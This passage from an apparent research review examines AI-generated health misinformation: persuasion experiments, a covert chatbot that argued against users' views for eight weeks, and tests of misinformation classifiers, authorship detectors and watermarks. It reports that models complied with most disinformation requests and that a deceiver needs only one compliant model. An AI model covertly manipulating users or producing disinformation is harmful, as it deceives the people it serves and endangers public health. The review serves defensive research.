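AI's advantage is clearest in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which 6,923 people were the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes, and the debaters among them had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

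| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best laypeople from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Most of this lead seems to come from how much the AI can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

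This helps explain why experiments with single posts and headlines find so little difference between AI and human writing. A post gives everyone about the same space, so the AI can't use its main advantage. It could still help an unskilled writer, because even when limited to human speed and length, the AI was about as persuasive as coached debaters, who had roughly twice the effect of random laypeople.

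Accuracy mattered little. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely tracked how far people changed their minds, and the number of accurate claims predicted this less well. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (a correlation of 0.05). This is weaker evidence than the comparison of persuaders, because the experiments didn't randomly vary the number of false claims, but it suggests that someone spreading health falsehoods would lose little persuasive power by making things up.

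*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) supports the same worry. The researchers measured people's belief in a specific conspiracy theory before and after a chat with an AI, and found that the AI could effectively convince people to believe the theory.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

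### Eight weeks of covert argument

The people in those experiments had agreed to discuss an assigned topic, whereas *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. The researchers built a general-purpose assistant and let 3,160 American voters get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

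When support for a payment of $1,500 a month was counted as a vote, eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert argument had a small but detectable effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

The covert group showed a smaller effect than the open conversation partly because basic income rarely came up. The assistant mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations in the covert group, and 40% of participants in that group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Even for people who received at least one argument because they were in the covert group, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, which is twice the average for the whole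 group but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

The mentions of basic income in the covert group were also weak. Sentences naming it came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Still, participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the assistant biased and less willing to keep using it. A company or government whose chatbot argued more forcefully would probably persuade more people, but more people would also notice.

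### From a conversation to a feed

A false post in a feed is more like a covert mention than an open conversation, because it is short, the reader didn't ask for it, and it can't respond to the reader's doubts. People in the expert-persuader experiments spent a median of 14 minutes in a conversation about policy, so using the AI's 13-point effect as the effect of seeing an AI-written post would be a serious mistake. Allen, Watts and Rand's estimate that seeing one false item lowers vaccination intentions by 1.5 points is a much better starting point.

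Repeated exposure might make up for the small effect of each post. The basic income experiment offers a little evidence against this. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for the topic went on to have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as people with the fewest openings, but their views didn't change more. Even they averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations, though, so the experiment is a poor test of what happens when someone sees the same rumour fifty times from what look like fifty different people.

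Basic income rarely came up because few people wanted to discuss it, but about a third of American adults reported using AI for health information or advice as of March 2026, according to DeVerna and colleagues. During an outbreak, many of them would presumably ask about the disease, which would give a manipulated chatbot far more chances to mislead people. A deceiver would first need to control a chatbot that people use, or find some way to corrupt its information.

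### From policy opinions to health behaviour

It is also unclear how well opinions about government policy stand in for decisions about one's own body. Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, and list compliance with public-health policy among the outcomes that still need testing. In their fourth experiment, which measured real behaviour, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a text conversation. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the comparison group, and professional canvassers by about 7 pence. This shows AI can move people to act, though giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than accepting an injection or going to an Ebola treatment unit.

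Direct evidence on health is limited. DeVerna and colleagues mention preliminary findings that language models can influence attitudes to HPV vaccination, but these again measure attitudes, not behaviour. The effect on behaviour in an outbreak could be smaller than the policy experiments suggest if people have firm views about vaccines or ask a doctor they know before deciding. It could also be larger, because a new disease leaves people frightened and with few settled opinions.

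A health falsehood can cause harm even if its effect on opinion fades within months, because people may act on it before then. The Nigerians who drank salt water did so within days of the text message. Someone who turns down a vaccine during a short vaccination campaign may not get another chance, even if the doubts later pass. A similarly brief change of opinion may have little influence on an election a year away.

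Another limitation is that participants in the persuasion trials were British or American and mostly took part for pay. In North Kivu, where most people heard about Ebola from friends and relatives, a stranger's well-argued text messages might have less influence than a neighbour's warning. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, since they tested their AI only against strangers.

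### Cost, quantity and refusals

AI-written falsehoods can increase harm without being more convincing than human ones, if people can make many more of them. The conversation experiments give some idea of the difference in speed. The average AI reply was 294 words long, which would take a person more than eight minutes at the elite debaters' pace. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, or about £23 for a ten-minute conversation, while DeVerna and colleagues describe the cost of generating personalised health misinformation as negligible. The canvassers were well-paid professionals, so AI would save less money when compared with ordinary commenters like the staff of the Internet Research Agency.

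*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a demonstration by Menz and colleagues in which language models and image generators produced invented stories from patients and clinicians, along with scientific-looking sources. The review distinguishes producing such content from studying its effect on an audience. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* found that language models can also produce election disinformation.

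In some experiments, models refused some of the requests for disinformation. GPT-3 produced disinformation in response to 80 of 102 requests, compared with 99 of 101 requests for accurate posts. GPT-4 refused none of Bashardoust and colleagues' requests in early 2023, but they reported that developers had since added stricter safeguards. These results are for old models, so they are weak evidence of how often current ones refuse. A deceiver also needs only one model that complies, so an average refusal rate across models would overstate the protection that refusals provide.

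Because AI makes falsehoods cheap to produce, someone could post a thousand versions of a claim, see which ones people share, and have a model write more like those. The resulting claims would have been selected in much the same way as the human rumours that participants in the COVID-19 experiment accepted half the time. The 36.3% figure for GPT-4's unselected claims may therefore underestimate how often people would accept claims from a persistent campaign.

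## Tests of detectors on human-written and AI-written falsehoods

If someone posts a thousand versions of a false claim, health agencies can't check each one by hand. Readers are also poor at telling which posts an AI wrote. Software might help with both problems. A misinformation classifier estimates whether a post is false, while an authorship detector looks for signs of AI writing. Researchers have trained misinformation classifiers mostly on human-written posts, so the classifiers also need testing on AI-written posts and on posts about other diseases.

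### How a misinformation classifier learns

In *Catching Zika Fever*, Ghenai and Mejova (2017) built a classifier to find Twitter posts that spread rumours about the 2016 outbreak of Zika, a mosquito-borne virus. They collected more than 13 million posts and looked for rumours already listed by WHO and the fact-checking site Snopes. They trained the classifier on judgements from health professionals and online crowd workers. Talk about the rumours came in sudden bursts, but once someone had spotted a questionable topic, automated methods could pick out the posts that spread it.

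Sikosana, Maudsley-Barton and Ajao (2026), in *A Multi-Branch Feature Fusion Approach for Health Misinformation Detection and Propagation*, describe a more recent classifier in enough detail to follow its training step by step:

1. People label each post true or false, usually by checking it against a fact-check or an official source.
2. The researchers divide the posts into 60% for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for the final test.
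3. A small language model converts each post into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. This team added 27 more for features such as exclamation marks, capital letters and words like "urgent".
4. The classifier turns the numbers into a probability that the post is false. If the post really is false and the probability is p, the penalty is −ln p. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.3.
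5. Software adjusts the classifier to reduce the total penalty, goes through the training posts several times, and keeps the version that does best on the second set. The researchers then score that version on the final test posts.

The classifier learns which wording tends to go with which label, and none of these steps checks medical facts. The classifier correctly labelled 97.8% and 99.3% of posts in two COVID-19 datasets, but only 80.4% of Twitter posts about mpox, the disease formerly called monkeypox.

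The 99.3% result probably depends a lot on how the dataset was built. Sikosana (2026) explains in *Does Neural Complexity Improve Health Misinformation Detection?* that the dataset's false items came from fact-checking sources and its true items from the verified accounts of news publishers, so a classifier could do well by recognising a publisher's style. On the other COVID-19 dataset, a simple method based on short sequences of words and letters beat a combination of five neural networks, scoring 0.957 against 0.927 on F1. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall (the share of false posts caught) with precision (the share of alarms that are right). If such a simple method is enough, the test can't require much understanding of health claims.

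Random splitting also makes these tests easier, because posts repeating the same claim can end up in both the training and test sets. *Categorising Fine-to-Coarse Grained Misinformation* (2021) kept all posts about a claim out of training before testing on that claim, which is closer to the situation when a new rumour appears, and performance fell significantly.

Small datasets are another problem. *PoxVerifi* (2022) reports 96% accuracy for an mpox classifier, but its dataset had only 225 claims, 170 of them true. A tool that labelled every claim true would have scored 76%.

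### How authorship detectors and provenance marks work

Some authorship detectors are trained like misinformation classifiers, but on texts labelled "human" and "AI". Others measure how predictable a text is to a language model, since AI models tend to choose likely words. The usual measure is perplexity, and a low value suggests AI authorship. If a model gives every word in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. A third method is to ask a chatbot who wrote the text.

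*Detecting the Machine* (2026) compares these approaches on pairs of human and AI answers. It first matches the answers for length so that a detector can't use length to tell them apart. It also describes detectors' loss of accuracy on text from unfamiliar AI models as underexplored. This problem matters for disinformation because a deceiver can choose a model that is unfamiliar to the detector.

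Provenance marks work differently, because someone adds them when the content is made. A watermark is a hidden signal in an AI model's output. In one common design for text, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half before each word, differently each time, and the model slightly favours one half. Anyone with the key can count the favoured words, which should make up about half of a human text. For a text of n words, of which g are favoured, the test score is:

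z = (g − n/2) ÷ (√n / 2)

Short posts provide weak evidence even when the watermark works perfectly. If a watermarked model picks favoured words 70% of the time, a 200-word article would contain about 140 of them, giving a score of 5.7, which human text would almost never reach by chance. A 20-word post would contain about 14, giving a score of 1.8, and about 6% of human posts of that length would score at least as high.

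Signed metadata is a record of where a file came from, protected by a cryptographic signature that no longer matches if someone alters the file. A health ministry could use it to prove that it made a video. But a screenshot doesn't include the record, and platforms can remove it when users upload a file. A deceiver can also use a model that adds no record, so a missing record is not evidence that a person made the file.

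### Moving a classifier from human to AI falsehoods

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Lies*, were the first to test directly whether existing misinformation classifiers work on AI-written health falsehoods. They started with 12,408 false items about COVID-19 from three published datasets, used software to group them into five topics, and took the 50 most representative items from each.

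Two researchers then reduced each of the 250 items to its basic story, its purpose and any evidence it cited, and used these to write prompts for GPT-3. One prompt asked for news-style instructions, attributed to a research study, on using boiling water to kill the virus. GPT-3 wrote one news item and one ordinary post for each original, 500 texts in all. This method is better than letting a model choose its own claims, because each AI text has a human counterpart with roughly the same story.

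GPT-3's texts had 89% fewer informal expressions than the human ones and 97% less internet shorthand such as "lol". They had 39% more emotional language and 52% more tentative language. About two-thirds added details. For example, one human post attributed a steam cure to unnamed doctors, and GPT-3's version quoted a named specialist at an American university hospital. Thirteen percent of GPT-3's texts contained statements of uncertainty, such as that more research was needed.

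The researchers then tested a classifier that had beaten 165 other teams' entries in a COVID-19 fake news competition. None of the test items had been in its training data.

| | Human-written falsehoods | GPT-3 falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Items tested | 500 | 500 |
| Missed | 2 | 27 |
| Recall | 99.6% | 94.6% |
| F1 | 0.998 | 0.972 |

The classifier caught almost 95% of the AI-written items, but missed over 13 times as many of them as human-written ones. Of the 27 AI-written items it missed, 21 mentioned an authority such as the government or WHO, and many read like official announcements. An official tone may therefore make falsehoods harder for software to detect.

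The same features undermine the advice people get about judging information. In 120 pairs of human-written and AI-written texts, GPT-3's news items emphasised the credibility of their sources significantly more often than the human-written ones, and its texts more often acknowledged other explanations. Readers taught to look for named experts and balanced language would often find both in GPT-3's texts.

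But the test included no true posts, so it couldn't measure false alarms. A tool that labelled everything false would have scored 100% on both sets. Some of the AI texts also weren't clearly false. One example post listed several false beliefs about COVID-19 and then recommended washing hands and wearing a mask. If the classifier had labelled that post true, the test would have counted it as an error. Texts like this may account for part of the drop in recall.

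A study cited in *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026) also found that AI-written falsehoods are often harder to detect than human-written ones because of their deceptive style.

### MM-Health: the same articles rewritten by five models

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Generation to Detection*, built a much larger test called MM-Health. It contains 34,746 news articles with images. Of these, 5,791 are human-made articles from earlier datasets, and the rest are AI-made counterparts, five for each original. The training and test sets use 5,776 of the human-made articles. To make the counterparts, GPT-4o summarised each original, five smaller models wrote new articles from the summaries, and image generators made new versions of the pictures.

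The researchers then asked general-purpose AI models, including GPT-4o, whether each article was reliable. GPT-4o's F1 score on unreliable articles was 0.33 for human-written text and 0.18 for AI-written text. The other models also did worse on the AI versions.

These scores probably understate how well the models performed. The researchers seem to have scored reliable and unreliable articles separately while still averaging over both labels, which would limit the score to about 0.5 once a model made one mistake. Many of the scores for reliable articles are 0.499 or 0.500, which fits this explanation. If it is right, GPT-4o detected about half of the unreliable human-written articles and 22% of the AI-written ones. This drop is still much larger than the one Zhou and colleagues found.

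The models were also bad at telling whether a person or an AI had written a text, with an average F1 of about 0.2 in the most detailed test. Some of them seem to have given almost the same answer every time. On the text of reliable articles, Qwen2-VL scored 0.493 when a person had written it and 0.003 when an AI had, so it must have labelled nearly everything as human-written. Llama-3.2-Vision scored 0.023 and 0.327, which suggests that it tended to label text as AI-written.

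Zhang and colleagues deliberately tested ordinary models that the public might use, so MM-Health doesn't show that specialised detectors would fail. GPT-4o is more than two years old, and newer models may do better. The AI versions raise the same question as GPT-3's texts, since an article written from a short summary may have lost the false detail that made the original unreliable. The AI versions were also shorter, at about 450 words compared with 850, so anyone who trains an authorship detector on MM-Health will need to stop it from relying on length.

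### Training on one outbreak and testing on another

Few studies have trained a classifier on one outbreak and tested it on another. *From Past Outbreaks to Future Threats* (Schlicht, Korenčić and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the outbreak record. It combines newly labelled posts about Ebola, Zika and mpox with an existing COVID-19 dataset, giving 10,258 posts from Twitter (now X), each marked as containing a conspiracy theory or not.

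Even when the training and test posts came from the same epidemic, F1 ranged from about 0.58 for Ebola to 0.81 for COVID-19. The team then trained classifiers on Ebola and Zika posts and tested them on the two later epidemics. For mpox, this could work almost as well as training on mpox posts. Adding more past epidemics helped, and the method worked best when the epidemics had similar conspiracy theories. This supports the idea that recurring themes help detect conspiracy theories. Classifiers may not transfer as well between epidemics for false cures or made-up case counts.

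The same study found that large language models given only a definition of a conspiracy theory and no training examples matched or slightly beat the trained classifiers. Old posts may therefore matter less for training detectors, though researchers would still need labelled posts to test the detectors. Errors often involved political criticism or satire, and Schlicht and colleagues advise against using such tools to filter content without human supervision.

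Mao, Zhao and Fang (2024), in *Early Detection of Misinformation for Infodemic Management*, explain why moving a classifier to a new subject usually makes it worse. If x stands for a post's features and y for its label, the data follow a joint distribution:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

Either part can change. A change in p(x), called covariate shift, means that people write differently, for example by using fewer positive words. A change in p(y | x), called concept shift, means that the same feature no longer implies the same probability that an article is true. In Mao and colleagues' data, the share of fake news rose sharply at one frequency of exclamation marks in articles about a disease outbreak, but stayed about the same at every frequency in entertainment news. They argue that earlier methods corrected only for covariate shift, and report better results from correcting for both.

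Medical facts can shift in the same way. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Domain Adaptive Graph Learning Framework to Early Detection of Emergent Healthcare*, give the example that COVID-19 vaccines do not contain a live DNA virus. An mpox vaccine does, so a system that applied the COVID-19 fact to mpox would label a true statement false. In their system, paid workers with medical expertise correct such facts before the system uses them on posts about mpox or polio. It outperformed the existing methods they compared it with.

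Another test shows how large the loss can be, although it measured attitudes rather than falsehood. Perikli, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2023), in *COVID-19 South African Vaccine Hesitancy Models Show Boost in Performance Upon Fine-Tuning*, applied models trained on South African COVID-19 posts to 20,604 posts about mpox. The models' F1 was 0.45, slightly below the 0.47 of a general word-based tool not trained on either disease. After further training on mpox posts, their F1 rose to 0.68 or 0.69. The task also changed, from classifying attitudes to vaccination to classifying fear of mpox and trust in the government's response, so the new disease can't account for the whole difference.

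By contrast, *Yesterday's News* (2024) found that classifiers trained on other news performed no worse on articles about COVID-19, which was missing from their training data. However, the classifiers missed many unreliable articles on both COVID-19 and subjects in their training data, and long news articles may contain more clues than posts.

These studies tested detectors on human-written falsehoods about a disease that was not in their training data, while Zhou and colleagues kept the same disease and tested AI-written falsehoods. AI-written falsehoods about a new outbreak would combine both changes, and the resulting drops in detector performance could add up or overlap.

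### Checking claims against evidence

Giving a detector evidence about a claim can make it rely less on wording. Bukar, Abduljalil and colleagues (2026), in *An Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Transformer Framework for Health Misinformation Verification*, tried this with 67 Nigerian claims about COVID-19, Lassa fever, cholera, measles and mpox. Their system searches a collection of trusted documents for relevant passages and uses them together with the claim to predict whether it is true, false or misleading.

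Retrieved evidence did not improve accuracy. The best model used none and got 71% right, or 10 of only 14 test claims. The version with evidence gave all 14 claims the same verdict and got 5 right. Its evidence was five general summaries, one for each disease, and it had only 42 claims for training, so this is a poor test of the approach in general. The same study cites a system that improved COVID-19 fact-checking by searching about 130,000 research papers.

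But research papers can't settle every outbreak claim. In April 2024, a video claimed that an outbreak of haemorrhagic fever had killed a student at a hospital in Kogi State, Nigeria. The state's health commissioner refuted it by reporting that the patient had tested negative for Lassa fever. No earlier document could have contained that result, so software can't refute claims like this until officials publish the facts.

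These tools have also been studied mostly in English. Farid, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages*, cite a review of 43 papers on detecting health misinformation, which found that 72% of the papers studied only English and two tested detection across languages. They translated an English dataset on mental health videos into Bangla, had native speakers and a health expert check it, and tested several small language models. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, was best at identifying the health claims. Translated posts are a limited substitute for posts written by Bangla speakers, who use their own slang and mention local remedies.

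A shared subject may help a classifier work across languages more than a shared language family does. Farid and colleagues describe research in which classifiers transferred well between Arabic and Chinese, apparently because both datasets dealt with COVID-19, but poorly between English and Polish. A classifier trained on English posts about Ebola might therefore help somewhat with Swahili ones.

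These tests do not cover AI-made video. MM-Health includes text and still images but leaves out short-video platforms such as TikTok, and the Bangla test used translated text. Neither shows whether software could recognise a fake pastor or doctor giving a video testimonial.

### How many alarms would be right

Running an authorship detector only on known falsehoods can help, because the detector raises many false alarms when AI-made posts are rare. Suppose that 10% of 100,000 outbreak posts are false, the same share as in the American Ebola sample with jokes excluded. Suppose also that AI made 11% of the false posts, a share taken from fact-checks, and none of the true ones, and that the detector catches 90% of AI-made posts and wrongly flags 5% of human-made ones.

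| | All posts | Only posts matched to a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made posts | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Human-made posts | 98,900 | 8,900 |
| AI-made posts flagged | 990 | 990 |
| Human-made posts flagged | 4,945 | 445 |
| Share of flags that are right | 17% | 69% |

Running claim matching first removes 90,000 true posts, and with them 4,500 false alarms, although the detector itself is no more accurate. The improvement would be smaller in practice because claim matching also makes mistakes.

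For 90% of its alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only 110 human posts. That limit is a false positive rate of about 0.11% across all posts and 1.2% among the matched posts.

The assumption that AI made none of the true posts is unrealistic. If AI wrote 5% of them, including leaflets from health agencies, the detector would flag 9,760 posts in total. About half of those would be AI-made, up from 17%, but only 990 (10%) would be both AI-made and false. As honest people use AI more, an authorship detector could become less useful for finding disinformation even as it becomes more accurate.

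Misinformation classifiers have the same problem. Judging by its published scores, the mpox classifier caught 83% of false posts and wrongly flagged about 22% of true ones. About half of the test posts were false, so 79% of its flags were correct. If only 10% of posts were false, that share would fall to about 29%.

### Old posts as a test of false alarms

The false positive rate affects these results so much that measuring it well may be the best use of the outbreak record. Posts from before 2020 suit this best because people almost certainly wrote them. The authorship of later posts is less certain. Zhou and colleagues assumed that people had written their 2020 collection, most of which predated public access to GPT-3 in late June that year, but acknowledged that they could be wrong.

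The H1N1 sample is large enough for a useful test. If a detector flagged none of the 243 false posts, researchers could be 95% confident that the detector's false positive rate on similar posts was below about 1.2% (3 ÷ 243), which is the rate required for matched posts in the example. Showing a rate below 0.11% would take about 2,700 posts with no false positives, and the full sample has 5,395.

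A detector that scores well on those posts might not do as well in a new outbreak. Slang, post length and platforms have changed since 2009, and many people now write with software that corrects or rephrases their sentences. This makes human and AI text harder to tell apart, a difficulty that an old archive can't reproduce. A detector may also have an unfair advantage if its developers used the same archive as examples of human writing. But a detector based on perplexity might wrongly flag old posts as AI-written if its language model had seen them in training, because familiar text is more predictable.

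Missing posts and articles are another concern. Schlicht and colleagues published post IDs rather than full texts, so other researchers can retrieve only the posts still available on X. Zhang and colleagues left tweets out of MM-Health because of X's restrictions, and found that many links to news articles no longer worked. News sites often remove outdated or misleading articles, sometimes after complaints. If the worst falsehoods disappear first, detectors may never be tested on the most useful examples.

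### Whether authorship matters once a claim is false

A fact-checker can refute the advice to drink salt water, and a platform can limit its spread, without knowing whether AI was involved. Rządeczka and colleagues similarly argue, from an experiment with Polish students, that teaching people to evaluate content may work better than teaching them to spot AI. About 70% of the students who read the accurate AI dialogue recognised that AI was involved, compared with 48.5% of those who read a pseudoscientific one. With 33 students per dialogue, the difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, people would suspect AI most often in accurate health advice.

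Authorship matters more when the falsehood is about who is speaking. If a video appears to show a real doctor recommending a supplement, proving that AI made the video proves that the endorsement is fake, even if the supplement is harmless. Authorship can also help investigators connect posts to a campaign, although they would need other evidence, such as shared accounts or timing, to show who ran it.

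Researchers who want to measure AI's contribution to an outbreak need the total share of AI-made posts, and they can estimate it without identifying every post correctly. If a detector flags a share F of posts, catches a share s of AI-made ones and has a false positive rate f, the estimated AI-made share is:

(F − f) ÷ (s − f)

In the example, the detector flags 5.935% of all posts, and the formula gives the correct answer of 1.1%. But if researchers believed the false positive rate was 4% when it was 5%, they would get about 2.3%, more than double the true share. If they believed it was 6%, they would get a negative number.

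Among posts matched to false claims, the same errors would give 12% or 10% instead of the true 11%. An imperfect detector could therefore give a fairly reliable estimate for known falsehoods, as long as researchers have measured its false positive rate on posts similar to the new ones. The estimate would cover only the claims on their list.

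## AI-made health falsehoods observed in circulation

The usefulness of an authorship detector in an outbreak depends partly on what share of the false posts are AI-made. The 11% assumed so far is the share among falsehoods that European fact-checkers chose to check in May 2026 on every subject, including migration and the war in Ukraine. A large collection of misleading posts from X suggests a much lower share for health. Outbreaks of hantavirus and Ebola in 2026 have also shown what people post when anyone can use generative AI, but the published counts don't separate AI-made falsehoods from the rest.

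### Monthly counts from fact-checkers

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which the EU helps to fund, collects monthly figures from a network of fact-checking organisations. In May 2026, 32 of them published 1,558 fact-checks, of which 175 (11%) dealt with content created or manipulated with AI, according to EDMO's *Hantavirus disinformation rekindles COVID and vaccines conspiracy theories* (2026). This share was three percentage points lower than in April.

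The share has since risen. EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) gives 15% for September. *Le proteste in Francia e in Italia alimentano la disinformazione xenofoba* (2026), from EDMO's Italian partner IDMO, gives an EU average of 18% for October, the latest month with a published figure. A year earlier, EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025) reported 12% as a record. NewsMeter's *OSINT Pulse* (2025) gives the count behind that percentage.

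| Month | Fact-checks | About AI-made content | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
| May 2026 | 1,558 | 175 | 11% |
| September 2026 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% |
| October 2026 | – | – | 18% |

A share based on about 1,500 fact-checks would rarely change by more than two or three points between months by chance alone, so fact-checkers really did deal with more AI-made content in the autumn than in May. It is less clear that AI made a larger share of all falsehoods, because fact-checkers can examine only a small part of what circulates.

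If AI-made fakes attract their attention, the share in the table will be too high. If fact-checkers often fail to recognise AI, it will be too low. Let s be the share of fact-checks about AI-made content, and let k be how many times more likely an AI-made falsehood is to end up in that count than any other falsehood. The true share is then:

s ÷ (s + k × (1 − s))

With s at 18%, the true share would be about 10% if k were 2, and about 31% if k were one half. These values of k are invented, and k can't be measured from EDMO's figures.

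The share also varies considerably between fact-checkers. Three Italian projects reported that 42 of their 133 fact-checks in October (31.6%) involved AI, well above the EU average for that month. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) puts the share at nearly a quarter of the British organisation's checks. Local events may explain some of these differences, since October's AI-made images in Italy were largely about protests there and in France. The EU average could therefore change because different organisations answer EDMO's questionnaire, even if what people post stays the same.

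None of these shares is specific to health. In September, 2% of the European fact-checks were about COVID-19 and 9% were about other health topics, but EDMO doesn't break down its AI count by topic. Its examples of AI-made content that month were about Ukrainian conscription, immigration, politicians and natural disasters. Only nine of the 133 Italian fact-checks concerned COVID-19 or other health topics, so at most nine of the 42 AI-made items could have been about health.

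Fact-checks are better evidence about popular items than about typical ones. In a Full Fact article, O'Leary describes a study with the University of Westminster of 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation, which people had seen tens of millions of times in total. Even 20 million views would average nearly 180,000 per item, though a few items may account for most of the views.

### Misleading posts on X

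Data from X allow a rough estimate for health. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) studied 82,076 posts that users had flagged as misleading through Community Notes between January 2023 and January 2025. In this system, users write corrections and X displays the ones that people with different views rate as helpful. The researchers used an AI model, Gemma 3, to identify displayed notes that mentioned AI-made content. Of the posts studied, 6,024 (7.3%) had at least one such note.

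Gemma 3 also sorted the posts by topic. It classified 3.8% of the AI-made posts as being about health, compared with 11.2% of the others. Those percentages correspond to about 229 AI-made health posts and 8,533 other health posts, so the AI-made share of misleading health posts was:

229 ÷ (229 + 8,533) ≈ 2.6%

The 2.6% share is less than a quarter of the fact-checkers' 11%, and a smaller share means that fewer of a detector's flags are right. In the earlier example of a detector run only on posts matched to a false claim, 69% of flags were right when AI had made 11% of the posts. Only about a third would be right if AI had made 2.6%, and 80% would be right at October's 18%.

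The 2.6% figure is old, though. The posts end in January 2025, and the tools for making images and video have improved a lot since then.

Drolsbach and colleagues compared AI-made misleading posts with other misleading posts. The AI-made posts were more often entertainment (19% versus 10%) and more often positive in tone. They also seemed less believable and less harmful. They came from smaller and newer accounts but spread further.

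The believability result is weaker than it seems because the ratings came from Gemma 3, not from readers. The model gave 77% of AI-made posts the lowest believability rating, compared with 62% of other posts. The researchers had told it that users had flagged every post as misleading, which a person scrolling through a feed wouldn't know. Human coders mostly agreed with the model, but they only compared posts it had rated low with posts it had rated high, which are easier to tell apart. About 5% of posts in both groups got the highest harmfulness rating, so the difference in harm comes from posts rated less harmful.

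The accounts behind AI-made posts were smaller only in relative terms, with an average of 596,000 followers compared with 882,000 for the others. A few huge accounts probably raise both averages, but these don't look like new accounts with no audience.

After adjustment for factors such as topic, media type and follower count, AI-made posts got 16% more reposts, 19% more likes and 12% more views than other posts. Without the adjustment, they averaged 40% more views, so they got about 10% of the views despite being 7.3% of the posts. Health posts, whether AI-made or not, tended to get fewer likes and views than posts on miscellaneous topics, the reference category.

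The finding on spread is subject to selection bias. The posts had more than 168 billion views in total, an average of about two million each, so the collection consists largely of posts that did unusually well. An AI-made post that few people saw would probably never get a note, so a campaign of a thousand such posts would barely appear in the collection. If an AI-made falsehood needs a larger audience than an ordinary one before somebody recognises it and writes a note, the AI-made posts in the collection would be more popular for that reason alone.

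### AI use that neither count picks up

Both the fact-checkers' counts and the X data depend on somebody noticing that AI was involved. People notice it more easily in pictures than in text, and 87% of the X posts identified as AI-made contained an image, a video or an animation, compared with 70% of the others. Readers in experiments could not reliably recognise AI-written text. An AI-written post about a fake cure would therefore usually have been counted as not AI-made, unless it came with a suspicious picture. The 2.6% is the share of misleading health posts in which users noticed AI and said so.

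People can also use AI to help create a false identity for sharing content, rather than to make the content itself. EDMO's *Weekly Pulse* (2026) describes a political case from Cyprus, where an X account published a covertly recorded video about campaign finance in January 2026. Fact-checkers found no sign of AI manipulation in the video, but the account was a false identity built up over a long period, with an AI-generated profile picture. A count of AI-made content or a detector that examined only the video would classify the video as human-made.

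The same method would work in an outbreak. An account with a false identity could post a real photograph of a burial team with a false caption. If the caption were typed by hand, neither it nor the photograph would contain AI-made material.

### Fake doctors, real doctors and what they sell

Impersonation is most useful when the real speaker is trusted, so doctors are an obvious choice. Gounder cites survey data in which 82% of people trusted their own doctor, far more than trusted content creators without medical training. The deepfakes of academics that Full Fact reported in 2025 relied on similar trust to sell supplements. Scams of this kind have continued, and EDMO's *Fake doctors, real scams* (2026) describes them as exploiting desperation.

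It is hard to say how common such videos are. The cases Full Fact described were on TikTok and Instagram, so the X data would not include them. Fact-checkers' counts could include them, but one fact-check about a fake doctor might cover a single video or several hundred.

People have also sold outbreak cures without using a fake face. In May 2026, one account that Gounder followed used Ebola to advertise a supplement that contained zinc and vitamin D3 and had not been tested in any clinical trial. An astrologer with nearly 100,000 followers blamed outbreaks on the positions of Mars and Saturn and offered paid readings. During the hantavirus outbreak that month, a real American physician suggested treating the disease with ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, while selling it online, according to EDMO. There is no good evidence that ivermectin works against hantavirus.

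Neither Gounder's Ebola examples nor EDMO's hantavirus examples include a deepfaked doctor. Gounder also cites an analysis of 53 leading sources of nutrition misinformation, in which 96% had a financial interest in their advice and one group used real or invented medical credentials. People can invent credentials without AI, but AI also lets them use a particular doctor's face and voice, including one the audience already knows.

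That could matter a lot in an outbreak, when a few officials and specialists appear on the news every day. It would also give investigators something definite to check, since the person shown can say that the video is fake.

### Hantavirus in May 2026

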